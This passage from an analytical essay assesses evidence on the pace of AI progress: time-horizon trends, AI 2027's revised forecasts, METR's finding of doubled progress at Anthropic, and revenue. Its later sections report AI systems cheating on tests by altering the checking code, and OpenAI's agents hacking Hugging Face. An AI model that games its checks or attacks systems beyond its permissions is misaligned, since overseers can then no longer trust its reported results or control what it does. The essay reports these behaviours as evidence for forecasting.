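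The fastest curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take

**T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T**

In this example the horizon becomes infinite after about 51 months. The starting value does not appear in the formula, so a horizon that started at 10 seconds instead of 10 minutes would become infinite at the same time. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* for relying on a curve of this kind with too little evidence or theory to support it.

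The usual defence is that long tasks may need few new skills. A person who can manage any three-month project can probably manage a six-month one, so going from three-month tasks to six-month tasks could be easier for AI than going from three minutes to six. This makes some acceleration plausible, but it does not justify choosing 10% rather than 2%.

The *AI 2027* team has since acknowledged an error in a graph of its predicted time horizons and built a new model. The error greatly affected how the forecast was graded. METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task that AI completes four times in five) was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph.

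The two versions' forecasts differ even more for the end of 2026. A central trajectory from the original model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by then, while a trajectory from the newer model, chosen to match the story's speed, reaches about a year. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours. To reach even 120 hours about ten months later, the horizon would have to double nearly five times, or once every two months. If it doubled every four months, it would reach only about 23 hours.

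*METR Time Horizons* offers another explanation for the fast growth of 2024 and 2025. AI companies had been quickly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Once that share is large, they can't increase it as easily, so the post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If this is right, the fast growth came neither from AI improving itself nor from a permanent change in the trend. It is worth including as a separate hypothesis because it predicts a slowdown even though AI is still getting better.

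The *AI 2027* team drew a different conclusion from the same period. It had pushed its forecasts later during 2025, but Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that it had moved them earlier again. His median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define that milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

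Some of this change came from data. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought horizons were doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now thought it was every four and Lifland every four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may be a good judgement, but it changes an auxiliary assumption, and making such changes often could hide a failure of the curve.

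### Research tasks inside AI companies

METR's horizons come from tests that researchers can score automatically. In late 2026, evidence from ordinary work inside AI companies pointed to shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI reaches an 80% success rate on real research tasks only when they would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests and general capability scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

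Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task would take a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the project might finish it up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, where nobody has tidied up the problem first.

A constant gap of 33 times would only delay the fast scenarios by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon increased much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, test scores increasingly overstate what AI can do for researchers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

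The same company's data look better at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A measure that requires 80% success can change slowly while AI becomes much more useful on longer tasks, especially if researchers can quickly discard its failures.

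OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The figures exaggerate AI's improvement if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit it, but understate the improvement if they grew more confident and handed over harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

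Its breakdown by type of work is more useful for comparing mechanisms. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A forecaster who expects bottlenecks would predict this unevenness, but it also fits the early part of an explosion, when AI still finds some tasks hard.

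Evidence about who supplies the ideas could better distinguish these possibilities. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

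A few interviews can't establish a trend, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. But Toner and colleagues thought choosing research directions would be among the hardest parts of the job to automate. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) described high-level planning by OpenAI's agents as rare. If several companies reported that AI had chosen the direction of important projects and that the projects had succeeded, this would be strong evidence against a lasting bottleneck in choosing research directions.

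Researchers' spending on agents is almost useless for comparing the rivals. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use rose from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but companies would spend more on useful agents whether or not another part of the work held them back.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The most important measurement so far comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

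METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

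Taken at face value, this puts the *AI 2027* story roughly back on schedule for the measure on which it had scored worst. In the story, the uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The story's figure covers only software improvements, whereas METR's covers total progress, including gains from more computing power. If half of normal progress came from computing power and that half did not accelerate, AI must have made the other half about 2.6 times as fast. But at the low end of METR's range, a total of 1.3, AI's contribution would be much smaller than in the story.

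Several other explanations could account for some of the doubling:

- **More computing power.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.
- **More spending overall.** Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.
- **Catching up.** Naam thinks Anthropic grew quickly partly because it started behind its competitors.
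- **Better human ideas.** After a big jump in capability with Claude Mythos, Anthropic credited human efforts and would not share details, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.
- **A slow starting period.** METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.
- **An easy yardstick.** The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at other work.

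These explanations can be true together, as with the Great Lakes, and METR's 80% figure is an estimate of one cause's share. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check the estimate because the public report lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

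METR's team had not expected much acceleration, Zvi writes, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Because the result surprised METR, it is less likely to reflect what the team hoped to find. METR had also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

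Unreleased models made a large difference. A forecaster who had only public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise little change in pace. Anthropic's own estimates rose from at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and to 1.9 when it added newer internal models. These estimates show how much an outside observer can miss, but because all three measure the same trend, they don't count as three observations of a doubling.

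In informal Slack polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was the most dramatic figure METR collected, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about two, so the polls and the index could both be right.

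### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A doubling does not establish that AI progress will keep accelerating. In its list of research notes, METR describes a paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in July 2026, on whether feedback from AI to AI research could sustain itself. The answer depends on how much a better AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

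Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much research, it arrives in 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87%, of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If it takes 1.8 times as much research, it arrives in 120% of the time, and progress slows. Because AI speeds up research equally in both cases, a forecaster needs several readings of the pace of progress, or a separate estimate of how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find, to tell the cases apart.

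METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Its staff interviews suggested that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. People were still involved throughout, so Anthropic had not yet reached the stage where the predictions of the explosion and bottleneck families differ most.

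Anthropic's index of AI-led research, which the company rated using its own models, shows that Claude led under 1% of its AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. But all four of Toner and colleagues' mechanisms predict such a rise at first, so the speed of Anthropic's progress is much better evidence for choosing between them.

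Evidence from the rest of the industry is less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, and the two figures cover different periods and versions of the index. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's pace and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

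If AI research automation were already causing a general acceleration, other leading companies should show it too. OpenAI's agents were also improving quickly, yet its index rose only slightly faster than Epoch's trend. This makes catching up a more plausible explanation for part of Anthropic's doubled pace. The next year of data should help test that explanation, because a company that has caught up can't keep gaining in that way. If Anthropic remained at the frontier and still improved at twice its old pace, catching up would be a much less plausible explanation.

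### Revenue and use in the wider economy

Revenue is one of the clearest measures on which events have matched or passed the predictions of *AI 2027*. After the grading, Lifland said that the leading AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of those predictions. Revenue growth has also sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

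Combined revenue growth could accelerate without any single company's growth accelerating. OpenAI had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic ten-fold. If one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows ten-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The combined rate rises because the faster company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing ten-fold a year once it has most of the revenue.

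Newman and Lifland disagreed about how much weight to give revenue as evidence. Lifland thought it deserved far more than anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI. Newman accepted that combined revenue of around $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was extraordinary for such a young technology. But he thought it was low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores implied, which would make sense if firms found them hard to use or the scores exaggerated their abilities.

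Both observations can be correct. Fast revenue growth counts against a simple version of slow diffusion in which firms spend little on AI for decades. It is much weaker evidence about whether hospitals, courts and factories have changed how they work, because software companies could be doing most of the buying. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, alone had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. To test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, researchers would need to break down the spending by industry and type of task, and measure how many working hours it affected.

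### Which readings are diagnostic

Newman had written that the explosive and gradual views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though it would take care to interpret and people might not change their minds. Newman then changed his sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much". The readings of 2026 support Lifland, because some of them separate the scenario families better than others:

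| Reading | Compounding acceleration | Bottlenecked progress | Early plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index rises steadily | Likely at first | Likely | Unlikely for long |
| Anthropic's pace doubles, mostly because of AI | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| AI completes more long research tasks | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Success varies greatly by type of task | Likely at first | Likely | Likely |
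| Researchers spend much more on agents | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| AI revenue grows several-fold a year | Likely | Possible | Possible |

The doubling at Anthropic is the most diagnostic measurement in the table. It resembles the signpost suggested earlier, in which an independent group reports a doubling of pace for four quarters in a row and attributes it to AI assistance. METR is independent, and its estimate covers about a year. But on a strict reading the signpost has not yet been met, because METR studied one company, used a different starting period, gave a range that includes much less than a doubling, and did not think AI was the main cause throughout. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

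The forecaster in the earlier example can still learn from this partial result. Suppose she thinks a report like METR's had a probability of 0.5 under compounding acceleration, 0.3 under bottlenecked progress and 0.1 under an early plateau. Her starting probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% would become 50%, 40% and 10%. The plateau becomes less likely, while bottlenecked progress stays as likely as before. If she thought that catching up or a slow starting period could easily have produced the same report during a plateau, she might raise the 0.1 to 0.2, and the results would be about 45%, 36% and 18%. These probabilities are invented, and she is choosing them after seeing the report, which she would have avoided by writing them down in advance.

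Benchmark results alone would change her view much less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But people can also expect it later because they doubt that benchmarks measure real ability. Epoch calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI startup Mechanize.

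### When models cheat

Time horizons have become harder to interpret because AI systems sometimes cheat on tests. For example, a system asked to repair a program might alter the code that checks the repair. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced three different time horizons depending on how METR scored cheating.

The effect can be large. Imagine that a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 45 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 40:

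| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 45 out of 100, or 45% |
| As success | 60 out of 100, or 60% |
| Leaves those tasks out | 45 out of 85, or 53% |

The 50% time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. No rule is right for every purpose. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. Leaving the tasks out may give a better estimate of the model's ability, but only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. It may have cheated because the tasks were too hard.

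The scoring rule could also create a false trend. If newer models cheat more often, steady improvement could look like a plateau when cheating counts as failure and like acceleration when it counts as success. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting all three figures for every model. A forecaster should choose one figure before the results arrive and use the others to check whether the choice matters.

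Zvi's *AI #197* describes another measure that OpenAI has since proposed, the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had its later training, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Such a model has no test program to tamper with. But the measure doesn't capture anything that reinforcement learning adds, so it could show a slowdown while AI agents kept improving.

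### When companies pause

Companies can also slow AI progress deliberately. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. It also put more people on safety. The recorded working time of its safety and alignment researchers rose by 77% between January and September, and grew particularly fast after the incident. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

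A pause in development can hide an acceleration. If AI assistance lets a company improve its models 20% faster, but the company stops work for two months of the year, its progress that year is 1.2 × 10/12 = 1 times what it was before. Someone who saw only the annual figure might conclude that AI assistance had achieved nothing. When the company resumes, it may release several months of improvements together, which would look like a sudden acceleration.

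Dividing progress by the months of active training would not fully correct for pauses. Researchers can keep developing ideas and running small experiments during a pause, and that work contributes to progress afterward. It would be better to compare periods long enough to include both the pause and the recovery, and to look separately at companies that did not pause. Companies could help by publishing the dates of each pause and the kinds of work it affected.

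A forecaster also needs to know why progress slowed. Companies keep trying to go faster under an early plateau or a bottleneck, whereas in a pause they choose not to, perhaps because their systems have become too capable to control safely. *AI 2027* includes a future in which people slow the work, so a deliberate pause would be poor evidence against its account of AI research, even if the pause made every date in the story wrong.
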